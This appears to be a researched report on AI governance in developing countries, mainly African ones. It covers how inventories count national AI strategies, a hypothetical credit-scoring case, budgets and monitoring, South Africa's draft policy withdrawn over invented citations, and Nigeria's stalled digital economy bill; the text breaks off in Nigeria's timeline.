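# AI governance in developing countries: why some have no formal AI policy and what follows for adoption

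## What a formal AI policy is, and what governs AI where there is none

AI governance is the laws, institutions and working practices through which governments, firms and courts direct the use of artificial intelligence (AI), software that predicts, classifies, recommends or writes, usually after training on large amounts of data. Over the past decade, many governments have adopted documents on AI governance. Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, and more than a dozen African governments have followed, according to Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, two scholars of technology law, in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Most African governments still have no such strategy, according to *AI governance in Africa*, a case study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The case study draws on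 a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries.

A formal AI policy is a national strategy, policy or law on AI that a government has officially adopted. Drafts and ministers' speeches do not count. In countries without a formal policy, people still use AI, and the firms and public offices that deploy it are still subject to laws written for banks, hospitals, shops and personal records.

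### One loan application, four kinds of document

In a hypothetical country, a market trader applies to a bank by phone for a loan to buy stock. The bank enters her income, account history and address into a model it bought from a foreign company. The company trained the model on records of earlier borrowers, including both those who repaid and those who didn't, to estimate an applicant's probability of default. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. The model puts the trader at 24%, and the bank sends her a text message refusing the loan.

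She does not know why. The score may also be wrong for many people like her. If the earlier borrowers were mostly salaried men in the capital, the model has little data on women who trade in cash and may overstate their risk. The bank's ordinary bookkeeping will not reveal this, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Finding the error takes a deliberate check, such as comparing the scores of men and women with similar finances, or lending to a small sample of applicants just above the cut-off and seeing whether they repay.

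What the bank owes the trader depends on which document, if any, her government has adopted.

| Document | What the government has done | What the bank must do | What the trader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Set aims and priorities, perhaps with a budget | Nothing | Lobby her representative |
| AI policy, in the narrow sense | Chosen principles and given tasks to ministries and regulators | Nothing, until a regulator makes a rule | Ask the regulator to act |
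| Soft law: guidelines, charters, codes | Stated the conduct it expects | Nothing on pain of a penalty | Cite it in a complaint |
| AI law | Enacted duties, with penalties | Whatever the statute requires, such as giving reasons or testing for bias | Complain or sue, as the statute allows |

A strategy can affect the bank without binding it. If the finance ministry pays for a national credit register under its strategy, lenders get better data. If the government promises an AI law within two years, the bank's lawyers start to prepare. These effects depend on someone carrying out the strategy, and Yilma and Mutung'u note in their allAfrica article that some African governments have yet to set up or fund the institutions meant to do so.

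Whether a document is called a policy or a strategy is an unreliable guide to what it can do. *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Okolo, 2024) classes Rwanda's document as a policy and those of Benin, Egypt and Kenya as strategies, but the OECD lists Rwanda's as a strategy. Whether such a text would help the trader depends on whether it places a duty on people outside government and whether an official or court has the power to enforce that duty.

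Soft law is hard to place in this scheme because guidelines can influence behaviour without penalties. Suppose the invented country's central bank publishes a guideline that lenders should give reasons when they refuse a loan. A bank has reason to comply because it needs the central bank's licence, while an unlicensed lending app has much less reason to. Such a guideline is also not a formal AI policy, since it comes from one regulator and covers one trade. A country can therefore have working guidance on AI in finance and still appear in an inventory as having nothing.

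AI laws are rarer than strategies. Kenya and Ethiopia had both introduced bills by June 2026. Both bills follow the European Union's risk-based approach, under which regulators ban systems that pose unacceptable risks and set requirements for others according to their risk. According to Yilma and Mutung'u in allAfrica, the Kenyan bill would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. A law of this kind could require testing and records for credit scoring, but lenders in both countries have no obligations under the bills while they remain drafts.

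### Existing law and the same loan

Most African countries already have data protection, consumer protection, cybersecurity and sector rules that can serve as a basis for overseeing AI, according to the OECD. Such existing law applies to AI even though it wasn't written for it. One advantage is that a rule about lending applies whether the bank uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or a loan officer's judgment, so nobody has to decide first what counts as AI.

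Suppose the trader's country has four such bodies of law. The details are invented, and real statutes differ a good deal.

- **Data protection law.** The bank needs a lawful ground for using her personal data, must keep the data accurate and must show them to her on request. She may discover that the bank recorded a repaid debt as unpaid, and she can make the bank correct it. But a copy of her data is not an account of how the model weighed them. Some data protection statutes also restrict decisions that software makes alone. The invented one has no such clause, and even where one exists, a bank may try to escape it by having a clerk approve every score.
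- **Banking supervision.** Central bank examiners want to know that the bank will survive, so they can ask how it checks its models and whether it holds enough capital against losses. A model that turns away good customers costs the bank some profit and puts no deposits at risk, which gives examiners little reason to look into it.
- **Consumer law.** The bank must not mislead customers and must disclose its interest rate and fees. These duties mostly protect people who get a loan. If the bank had advertised a personal review of every application, the trader would have a case; otherwise she probably has none.
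- **The constitution.** An equality clause forbids discrimination by sex or ethnic origin. In some countries such a clause binds private companies, in others only the state. Either way the trader would have to show that the bank treats women worse, and the evidence, thousands of other people's scores, is in the bank's hands.

None of the four requires anyone to give the trader reasons she could act on, such as that six more months of account records would bring her under the 20% line. Nor does any of them require anyone to test the model for bias, before or after launch. A judge might one day read both duties into a general word like "fair". Until then the bank faces regulatory uncertainty, meaning it does not know which rules will apply to its model, who will enforce them or when they will change.

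The bank is responsible for its own lending, but it may be unable to explain a foreign supplier's model if the model's workings are confidential under the contract. The central bank has no authority over a company in another country. Governments have few ways to influence AI systems that firms build and run abroad, though the OECD mentions taxing revenue earned locally and setting conditions for market access.

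Weak enforcement may matter more to the trader than any gap in the law's wording. Many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up the oversight body, or have set one up without the resources to enforce the law, Yilma and Mutung'u write in allAfrica. They doubt that a new layer of AI law would fare better. The OECD similarly says that most countries have institutions with a relevant mandate but limited technical capacity to judge risks specific to AI. Where capacity is short, it suggests, enforcing existing law may do more good than creating new bodies. That judgement comes from a workshop and comparisons between countries, not from measured results. It does fit the loan case, where an examiner able to test a scoring model could help the trader under existing law, but an AI statute would not help without such an examiner.

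### Income groups and "least developed" countries

"Developing country" is a loose term, and research on AI policy mostly relies on the World Bank's income groups instead. The Bank takes a country's gross national income, which is everything its residents earn at home and abroad, divides it by the population, and converts the result into dollars by a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. It revises the groups every 1 July. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives these thresholds for income per person in 2025:

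| Group | Income per person |
|---|---|
| Low-income | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle-income | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle-income | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High-income | More than $14,375 |

"Low-income and middle-income countries" covers the three income groups below the high-income line: low, lower-middle and upper-middle. The richest middle-income country can have twelve times the income per person of the poorest. Writers also define the phrase differently. Okolo, for example, uses it only for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so her statements about such countries do not cover upper-middle-income ones.

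A country's income group also doesn't measure what its government can do. Togo rose from low-income to lower-middle-income in 2026, and the deciding factor, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), was a census that cut its population estimate by 11.7%. With total income unchanged, that raises income per person by about 13%, but it doesn't add staff to Togo's ministries to write or enforce rules on AI.

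"Least developed country" is a United Nations status, separate from the World Bank's income groups, that brings trade preferences, technical assistance and discounts on UN contributions. The United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category* sets out three tests for it. In the 2024 review, a country had to have an average income below $1,088 per person, score low on an index of health and education, and score high on an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. The country must also agree to the label. To leave, it must normally pass the exit threshold on two of the tests in two consecutive reviews, three years apart. The exit threshold for income is higher, at $1,306. A country with an average income of $1,250 per person can therefore be lower-middle-income under the World Bank's classification and still be below the UN's income threshold for leaving.

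The UN page lists 44 such countries. Laos left the group on 24 November 2026 (World Trade Organization, 2026), which makes 43. Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave on the same day, but the UN General Assembly gave each three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026).

Low income does not rule out a formal AI policy. Rwanda and Senegal are both on the UN's list of least developed countries, and the OECD dates Rwanda's national AI strategy to 2022 and Senegal's to 2023.

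### Two international texts that are not national policies

Nearly every government without an AI policy has accepted at least one international text on AI. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted by acclamation the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022). It addresses both gaps in the trader's case. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. Where the effects on someone are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise more than low-risk, a meaningful explanation should come with the decision. Those who build or use AI should make all reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory results, and people harmed by biased decisions should have an effective remedy. But member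 states apply these provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures each of them needs. If the trader cites the Recommendation to her bank, the manager can agree with it and still refuse the loan. UNESCO has since built a readiness assessment to help governments turn the text into national measures.

African governments also have the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council endorsed in Accra in July 2024. It is a plan for using AI for development, and it calls for unified national approaches among member states, which presupposes that those states will write their own policies. In Accra, as at UNESCO, governments acted together as members of an organisation. Doing so did not put a ministry in charge at home, set money aside or place a duty on a bank. Each government has to take such steps itself,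 through a document it adopts for its own country.

Okolo argues that many governments without a formal AI policy lack the capacity to draft and enact comprehensive rules, and that poverty, infrastructure and climate change often come first. That is plausible, but Rwanda and Senegal show that it cannot be the whole explanation, at least for strategies, which cost less to write than laws do to enforce.

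The other question is whether the lack of a policy changes adoption, meaning the use of AI by people, firms and public bodies. The OECD holds that predictable rules reduce uncertainty and support innovation, and that gaps in regulation can undermine trust. Consistent with this view, the bank in the example might shelve its model until the rules are clear. But it might instead launch the model sooner because no rule prevents it, or ignore policy because its real difficulty is that most applicants have no credit records.

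## How many countries have a policy: what the inventories count

By 30 September 2025, 73 of 135 countries had adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent framework and 62 had not, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. This is the most recent worldwide count. The Center, a think tank in South Africa, hired one local expert in each country to gather the evidence for its Global Index on Responsible AI.

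The true number of countries without a policy is higher, because the Center's index does not cover the whole world. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 countries in its 2025 index, 60 more than the Center, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*. If none of those 60 had a policy, 122 countries would be without one, and the share with one would fall from 54% to 37%. The real figure for September 2025 is between 62 and 122, probably in the upper part of that range, since the countries outside the Center's index include 15 African states and, it seems, every Pacific island state.

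Poorer countries are less likely to have an AI strategy. By 2023, two thirds of developed economies had one, compared with 30% of developing countries outside the least developed group and 12% of the least developed (about five countries), according to figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, on the eTrade for all website.

That last share is out of date. Seven African countries on the UN's list of least developed countries appear in the OECD's April 2026 table of adopters: Benin, Ethiopia, Lesotho, Mauritania, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. Nepal also has a strategy, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. That makes eight of the 43 countries still on the UN's list, or 19%. Lesotho and Mauritania are doubtful cases, and without them the share is 14%. Both percentages are minimums, because they count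 only countries named in these two sources.

Stanford HAI reports that more than half of the AI strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Its data build on those of Oxford Insights, which record whether a government has published a strategy but not whether anyone has carried it out.

### The patchwork by region

The OECD table lists 17 African countries with a national strategy. Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia adopted theirs between 2018 and 2022. The table lists Ghana, Benin, Senegal and Zimbabwe under 2023, Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zambia under 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria under 2025. The other 37 of Africa's 54 states, a little over two thirds, have no listed strategy. One of them, South Africa, has a policy framework from 2024 and is still developing a strategy. Morocco is the only country on Africa's Mediterranean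 coast without a listed strategy, and no Central African country has one.

**South and Southeast Asia.** Stanford HAI names two recent adopters in South Asia, Sri Lanka and Nepal. Sri Lanka formalised its plans in 2024, along with Ghana, Nigeria, Uzbekistan and Zambia, according to a Tashkent Times report on the 2024 Oxford Insights index. Several large Southeast Asian countries are not among the newcomers because they started earlier. Indonesia's national strategy dates from 2020, Vietnam's from 2021 and Thailand's from 2022.

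Besides its 2024 plans, Uzbekistan has a presidential target of training five million AI specialists by 2030, according to The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*. Kazakhstan had a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development by December 2025. A ministry can write and enforce a policy, but its existence does not show that the country has one, and an inventory of documents will not include the ministry.

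The Global Center on AI Governance publishes a top five for each region. Its list for Oceania has only two entries, Australia and New Zealand, which implies that the index covers no other country there. Three Pacific states, Kiribati, the Solomon Islands and Tuvalu, are on the UN's list of least developed countries. The worldwide count of 73 therefore contains no information about them, so their absence from it does not prove that they have no policy.

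In Latin America and the Caribbean, Costa Rica and Jamaica have new frameworks, and Mexico was still developing a strategy when Stanford HAI compiled its 2026 report. Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Colombia lead the region in the Global Center's index, and all four score higher than any African country. The index gives credit for the content of laws and policies and for the work of civil society, so a high score does not by itself show that a country has a national strategy.

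### Why the African totals disagree

Published counts of African countries with an AI policy or strategy in mid-2025 include 9, 12 and 16. The highest comes from *Only 16 African countries have launched national AI strategies*, a chart by the Nigerian media company Intelpoint, which gives its source as "online sources". The counts vary mostly because the inventories differ in their cut-off dates, how they treat drafts and who supplies their information.

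The cut-off date matters because governments have adopted so many of these documents so quickly. Counting the countries in the OECD's table gives 8 at the end of 2023, 12 at the end of 2024 and 17 at the end of 2025. A list from December 2024 would therefore be five countries short a year later, even if it was accurate when compiled.

Even the year of adoption can be uncertain. The OECD dates Rwanda's document to 2022, while *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) dates it to 2023. The OECD lists Ghana under 2023, but Oxford Insights counted it among the countries that formalised their plans in 2024. A government may write a document one year, approve it the next and launch it the year after, and any of these years could reasonably be given as the date.

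Whether drafts are counted makes a larger difference. The inventory that counted 9 countries with a strategy also listed 9 more that were writing one, for a total of 18, two more than Intelpoint's. If Intelpoint counted well-advanced drafts as launched strategies, that would explain most of the gap between 9 and 16, but confirming this would require both lists of countries.

"Drafting" can mean different things. In an October 2025 report for Column, a British content and research firm, Shehu and Onunwa found that Zimbabwe had a second full draft, while the Republic of Congo had only advertised for a consultant to write one. They counted about 34 African countries with no AI policy or roadmap. *Bridging the Gap*, in which the Nairobi digital law organisation Lawyers Hub announced a 2026 index, lists about 15 states as adopters and another 24 as drafting, which leaves only about 15 with neither.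 Some governments surely began work in the months between the two reports, but 19 is a lot, and a looser definition of drafting probably explains part of the change.

Finally, the inventories differ in their sources. For Togo and Uganda, the OECD relied on what officials said at its Nairobi workshop. Officials know about work that is not public, but they also have a reason to present it as further along than it is. Shehu and Onunwa relied on online documents and news reports, which guards against such exaggeration but misses whatever a government has not posted. The Global Center and Lawyers Hub used researchers in the countries themselves.

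The OECD table and the country profiles by Shehu and Onunwa both treat eleven countries as having a finished strategy or policy: Algeria, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. They differ on seven others.

| Country | OECD, April 2026 | Shehu and Onunwa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Adopted 2025 | Draft of 2024 |
| Mauritania | Adopted 2024 | Draft, not formally adopted |
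| Lesotho | Adopted 2025; also listed as developing a strategy | Second draft |
| Zimbabwe | Adopted 2023 and again 2026 | Second draft |
| Tunisia | Adopted 2022 | No profile |
| Libya | Adopted 2025 | No profile |
| Cameroon | Not listed | Launched July 2025, text not public |

The two inventories are six months apart, so some of the drafts may have become policies in between. That cannot explain Mauritania, which the OECD lists as an adopter in 2024 but which Shehu and Onunwa found still had not formally adopted a policy in October 2025. Cameroon's government announced a strategy running to 2040, with targets of 12,000 jobs and 60,000 trained specialists, but did not publish the text. Cameroon can therefore be included only in an inventory that counts announcements without a published document.

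Two counts can also reach the same total with different countries. Shehu and Onunwa's profiles describe twelve finished strategies or policies, the eleven above plus Cameroon's. The OECD's table also has twelve adopters up to the end of 2024, but only nine countries are in both groups.

### Nigeria's three labels

Inventories have variously listed Nigeria as still drafting, as having a policy from 2024, and as having a strategy from 2025. In July 2025, a single Intelpoint page gave two of these classifications. Nigeria was "still drafting" in a bullet point but was included in the paragraph below among the countries that had launched a policy or strategy.

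The strategy's history explains most of this. The government held a four-day drafting workshop with academics, companies and civil society groups in April 2024 and published a draft that year. The copy Shehu and Onunwa link to has 1 August 2024 in its file name. Oxford Insights counted Nigeria as having formalised its plans in 2024, so it evidently accepted a published draft. The OECD lists Nigeria as a 2025 adopter and cites a later file, with 19 September 2025 in its name. The Global Center on AI Governance also dates the strategy to 2025 in the second edition of its index, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*. Shehu and Onunwa still called the document a draft in October 2025 and linked to the older file.

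"Drafting" was therefore the right label for 2024 and most of 2025, and "2025" is the best label now. The "2024" label is right only if publishing a draft counts as having a policy. Even the 2025 label is somewhat uncertain, because a file on an official website is weaker evidence of adoption than a recorded cabinet decision, such as the Benin Council of Ministers' decision to adopt the country's strategy in January 2023.

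Counting a draft as a policy matters for research on whether policies affect the use of AI. A researcher who compares AI use in countries with and without a policy in 2024, and puts Nigeria in the first group, would treat Nigerians' AI use that year as evidence of a policy's effect when the country had only a draft.

### Zimbabwe and Lesotho in the OECD's table

The OECD's list of adopters has 18 entries for 17 countries, because Zimbabwe appears under both 2023 and 2026. The 2023 date is doubtful, because by mid-2025 Zimbabwe's government had only reached a second draft. It was promising a launch by October, but Shehu and Onunwa found no final document that month. If the 2026 date is correct, the OECD's totals fall to 7 for the end of 2023, 11 for 2024 and 16 for 2025, and reach 17 only in 2026.

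Lesotho's double entry is different. It appears on the list of adopters for 2025 and also, with the same year, in a row headed "Policy framework, strategy under development", next to South Africa, Togo and Uganda. Both entries could be correct if Lesotho finished a general policy in 2025 and was still writing the accompanying strategy. But South Africa has a policy framework and no strategy, and the OECD does not count it as an adopter. Treating Lesotho the same way would reduce the total to 16.

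Neither correction changes the broad result that most African governments have no finished AI strategy or policy. The two sources agree that 11 countries, a fifth of African states, had one. Counting every country that either source accepts, including Cameroon, raises the total to 18, or a third.

### Budgets, laws and monitoring

A count of documents gives a brochure the same weight as a funded plan with yearly targets. Two African projects have tried to improve on this by scoring what governments have done with their documents.

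Shehu and Onunwa score each country on twelve criteria in four groups:

- **Policy design:** whether the strategy is final, how specific it is, and whether an institution is responsible for it.
- **Implementation capacity:** whether there is a budget, whether participation was broad, and whether projects have started.
- **Governance and accountability:** legal frameworks, ethics and monitoring.
- **External engagement:** work with other African countries, work with the rest of the world, and foreign investment in AI.

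The maximum score is 24, which implies two points for each criterion. Egypt and Ethiopia come first with 20, followed by Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa with 19. Botswana comes last with 3. The paper does not include the scores for each criterion, so readers cannot check the totals. It also describes its sample as 20 countries but profiles 24, and it gives Tanzania 10 points in one paragraph and 13 at the end of the same profile.

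A finished strategy can add only a couple of points, so the score is a poor guide to whether a country has one. South Africa, with a draft, scores 19, more than Ghana, Rwanda or Algeria, which have adopted documents. Lesotho also has a draft and scores 16, while Benin has an adopted strategy and scores 13. Namibia has a readiness assessment but no strategy, and is one point behind Cameroon. A country can get up to six points for external engagement, by hosting summits and attracting data centres, without having written any policy document.

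The profiles are more useful than the totals. Of the twelve countries with a finished document, six have a specific sum attached to it or to the work it describes:

| Country | Sum | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | KSh 152 billion (about $1.1 billion) to 2030 | In some passages a budget, in another an estimate |
| Senegal | CFA 26 billion (about $46 million), 2024–2028 | Cost of the plan |
| Benin | CFA 4.68 billion (about $8.3 million) | Estimated cost, partly for donors and companies to meet |
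| Ethiopia | 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) | Federal budget for the national AI institute, July 2025 |
| Mauritius | Rs 25 million | 2025–2026 budget for AI in the public sector |
| Zambia | K8 million (about $335,000) | Allocation for rules, training and awareness |

Only Ethiopia, Mauritius and Zambia clearly have money to spend on their AI plans, rather than just an estimate of what the plans would cost. Kenya does too if its figure is a real commitment. Zambia's sum would pay for a small office and some workshops. Rwanda, which has one of Africa's best-known AI policies, has said it needs $76.5 million over five years but has no budget line for AI.

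Shehu and Onunwa conclude that no country has a binding AI law. Their profile of Mauritius includes an exception, a set of 2021 rules that bind only firms using robots or AI to give investment advice. Yilma and Wodajo (2026) are slightly more positive in *Strategy as governance* (*Science and Public Policy*), concluding that a few African states have turned their strategies into legislation or other concrete measures, while the rest have not.

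Monitoring is nearly as rare. Egypt's strategy has indicators tied to milestones after one, three and five years. Benin's also has indicators, but the government has published no results. Zambia keeps its indicators in a wider policy on information technology. The remaining nine mention monitoring in general terms or not at all. Lesotho's draft sets out inputs, outputs and timelines in more detail than most of the adopted documents.

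The second project, the Africa AI Governance Index 2026, covers all 54 African states. Lawyers Hub had 97 fellows, working in their home countries, score each state on 80 indicators and link every score to its evidence. The indicators fall under eight weighted headings, and every part of Africa scored highest on "Strategy & Vision" and lowest on "Implementation & Impact". Lawyers Hub calls protected budgets, independent oversight bodies and measurable monitoring "exceptionally rare" but gives no number for any of them. It also reports that none of the strategies it assessed explicitly addresses the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies, a job that many Africans do.

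The result agrees with Shehu and Onunwa's, and it rests on a larger group of researchers with better local knowledge. But it partly reflects how the index defines its scores. A government can score well on strategy by publishing one document, while a good score on implementation takes years of spending and staff. Many countries whose strategies are only a year or two old would probably show the same pattern. Showing a real failure would require comparing countries whose strategies are the same age, or one country's scores across editions, and the index has had only one edition so far.

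The weight given to each heading can also change a ranking. Ghana's African AI Governance Index Foundation, which runs a separate project with a nearly identical name, started work in February 2026, according to Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa’s digital future*. Kessben Online reports that the project gives 15% of the total to strategy and vision and 10% to implementation and impact. A country with a perfect strategy and no implementation therefore gains more from these two headings than one that has put many projects into practice without a strategy.

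The Global Center on AI Governance provides the best evidence on binding rules outside Africa. Of 215 recent AI-related frameworks worldwide, 164 are non-binding. The Center also counts the topics that each country's frameworks cover, such as children's rights or transparency, and calls each one a "case". In the countries it classes as the Global South, 78% of cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The average number of topics covered per country in the South rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions of the Center's index, and most of the growth was in soft law.

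The Center then looked for signs that governments had acted on these commitments, such as a budget, an institution or a programme. It found them for 55% of commitments worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In Africa, it found them for about 66% of commitments on labour and skills and about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. A plausible reason is that an education ministry can start a training course with donor money and existing staff, whereas acting on a commitment about bias or transparency usually requires a regulator with the power to inspect someone else's system.

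### Changes during 2026

Inventories of this kind go out of date within months. In July 2026 CIPIT (2026), a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, published a study of four East African countries. It found that Kenya and Rwanda had adopted national AI instruments but were still working on coordination, data governance and implementation. CIPIT describes the study as a baseline for tracking later changes. It gives no scores or ranks, which avoids the problems of weighting but makes comparisons harder.

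In June, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* that Libya's prime minister, Abdulhamid Dbaiba, had announced an AI ethics charter and a strategy with 35 initiatives. The OECD had already listed Libya in April as an adopter in 2025, so the announcement may have been a relaunch of the same plan or the launch of a new one. Libya has also had rival governments in the west and east for most of the time since 2014. It is doubtful that a strategy from one of them is a policy for the whole country, and none of the inventories has a category for such cases.

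Gabon was close to adopting a national AI strategy at the end of the year. In late November, its officials and development partners reviewed a draft for 2026–2030, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). The government had set up a national technical committee on AI in 2023 but still had no adopted strategy three years later. In that time it had completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, and it also had a $72.4 million digital programme with World Bank funding to build on.

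## Why some governments have no policy: evidence from case histories

Gabon's government has drafted a strategy but has not yet adopted it. Other governments have never started a draft, and some have adopted a strategy but no law to go with it. These outcomes may have different causes. At least six explanations are plausible, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
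|---|---|
| Too few skilled officials | Small administrations start late, depend on consultants and produce drafts with errors |
| No money | Richer countries adopt first, and work stops when a budget or grant runs out |
| War or more urgent needs | Work stops during a war or disaster and picks up afterwards |
| Ministries competing for the mandate | Rival drafts or bills put different bodies in charge, and texts wait for ministries to agree |
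| Reliance on existing law or a regional body | Officials apply or amend old laws, or use a regional text, and draft nothing of their own |
| A deliberate choice to wait | Officials name what they are waiting for, such as results from the European Union's AI law, and set no deadline |

Several of these causes usually occur together. A poor country tends to have few AI specialists, and a war drains the budget and weakens the ministries. Officials' explanations are not conclusive, because a minister who has chosen to wait may find it easier to blame the budget.

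The order of events can rule out some explanations. If a delay begins after a ministry has finished a draft, a lack of people able to write one did not cause it. South Africa, which has no final policy, and Nigeria, which has no AI law, are useful cases of this kind. Mauritius and Ethiopia are useful contrasts because both have adopted a strategy despite obstacles that might have been expected to prevent it, a small population in Mauritius and war in Ethiopia.

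### South Africa's withdrawn draft

Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official at South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, told MPs in February 2026 that South African officials began work on an AI framework in 2020 and led the drafting of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Timeline for SA’s national AI policy revealed*). The department published a policy framework in August 2024, after studying the EU's AI law and the strategies of the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda. South Africa relied on self-regulation in the meantime, according to iAfrica's *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027*.

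Turning the framework into a draft policy took another 20 months. The department received 32 submissions on the framework and then consulted the government's five "clusters", groups of ministries that work on related subjects. By February 2026 all five had agreed that the policy should go to Cabinet. Some MPs still thought the process was too slow, and the department's director-general agreed that the department should review its time frames. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had earlier said that consultation in South Africa has many layers and that nobody was deliberately delaying the policy.

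Cabinet approved the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on 25 March, and the department published it on 10 April with 60 days for public comment. In it, the department called the text a work in progress and said it had deliberately left some wording open. The policy was already behind schedule, because it was due to be finalised in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before publication.

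Two weeks later, News24 reported that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April in a statement on X, which the law firm Fasken reproduced in *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). He wrote that the false sources had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The department later said that up to six references were invented.

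On 26 May, Malatsi told MPs that the department had noticed nothing wrong until News24 published its story. He described a "massive oversight and non-disclosure" about the use of AI in writing the policy, according to MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa’s botched AI policy announced* (2026). The department suspended two officials while it investigated. It also appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel advises on which positions to keep and recommends real sources to replace the invented ones, but the department redrafts the policy, according to Mzekandaba's *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (2026).

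Malatsi's claim at the same hearing that few people had contested the substance of the draft is doubtful. ITWeb Brainstorm, a South African technology magazine, reported that experts in several industries had complained about its wording and bureaucracy. One problem was that the draft would have created six new regulatory bodies while also giving existing bodies the job of regulating AI. Malatsi said he withdrew the draft because of its references, but even with perfect references it would still have faced a dispute over who should regulate AI.

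South Africa's Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the country's draft AI policy on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The withdrawal took legal effect with a notice in the Government Gazette dated 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The timetable for a replacement has since slipped.

| When officials gave the timetable | Draft goes to Cabinet | Public comment | Final policy |
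|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | March 2026 | 60 days after publication | About September 2026 |
| May 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 | By the end of March 2027 |
| October 2026 | By March 2027 | After Cabinet has seen it | After public comment |

The October dates come from *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). Malatsi had already said in September that the date for Cabinet was March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026).

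In December 2026, South Africa therefore had no adopted AI policy and no AI law. The August 2024 framework still existed, because the withdrawal notice covered only the draft. The government had changed its approach and now planned to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, according to van Rooyen's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026). The change is smaller than that title suggests, because the withdrawn draft had also left sector strategies to working groups. In late November, officials told MPs they had no mandate to brief them on the redraft, while the parliamentary committee considered a proposal for a separate AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

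The invented references account for only a small part of the delay. If public comment opens in April 2027, the withdrawal will have added about a year to the more than five years the government had already taken to produce the draft.

A national shortage of experts does not explain those five years, since all seven members of the panel work in South Africa. A shortage inside the department is a more plausible explanation, because nobody there took the few minutes needed to check that a journal existed. But a well-staffed department could make the same error through poor supervision or haste, and MPs were pressing for an earlier date.

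Lack of money is a weaker explanation, because the department planned to secure funding only after finalising the policy. Competition between ministries probably took up some of the time before February 2026, while the clusters were still discussing the text. It explains less of what happened later, because all five clusters had agreed by then.

Existing law may have made the delay easier to tolerate. The draft lists more than a dozen statutes and policies that already bear on AI, including laws on data protection, cybercrime and copyright. But a parliamentary committee found that the data protection and cybercrime laws were not designed for harms such as algorithmic bias, according to a document from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments. The committee planned to amend existing law, notably the Electronic Communications Act. There is little sign that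 the government chose to wait, since it kept setting deadlines and Malatsi warned MPs about a prolonged "policy vacuum".

### Nigeria's strategy and its unfinished bill

Nigeria has a national strategy but no AI law. The closest it has come to one is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which covers electronic transactions and online public services as well as AI. The bill passed its first reading in July 2024, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The Senate passed it at second reading on 8 July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025).

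Since then, officials and reporters have repeatedly expected the bill to become law within weeks or months:

- **November 2025.** The bill was due to go to President Bola Tinubu that week, according to the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025). The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said that Tinubu would sign it before the end of the month, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu Will Sign Landmark Digital Bill Into Law This Month*.
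- **January 2026.** Nigeria would probably enact the bill by March, according to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026). Another report had the National Assembly only considering it by then (Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law*).
- **July 2026.** The Act would be ready "in weeks", according to the headline of ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026).

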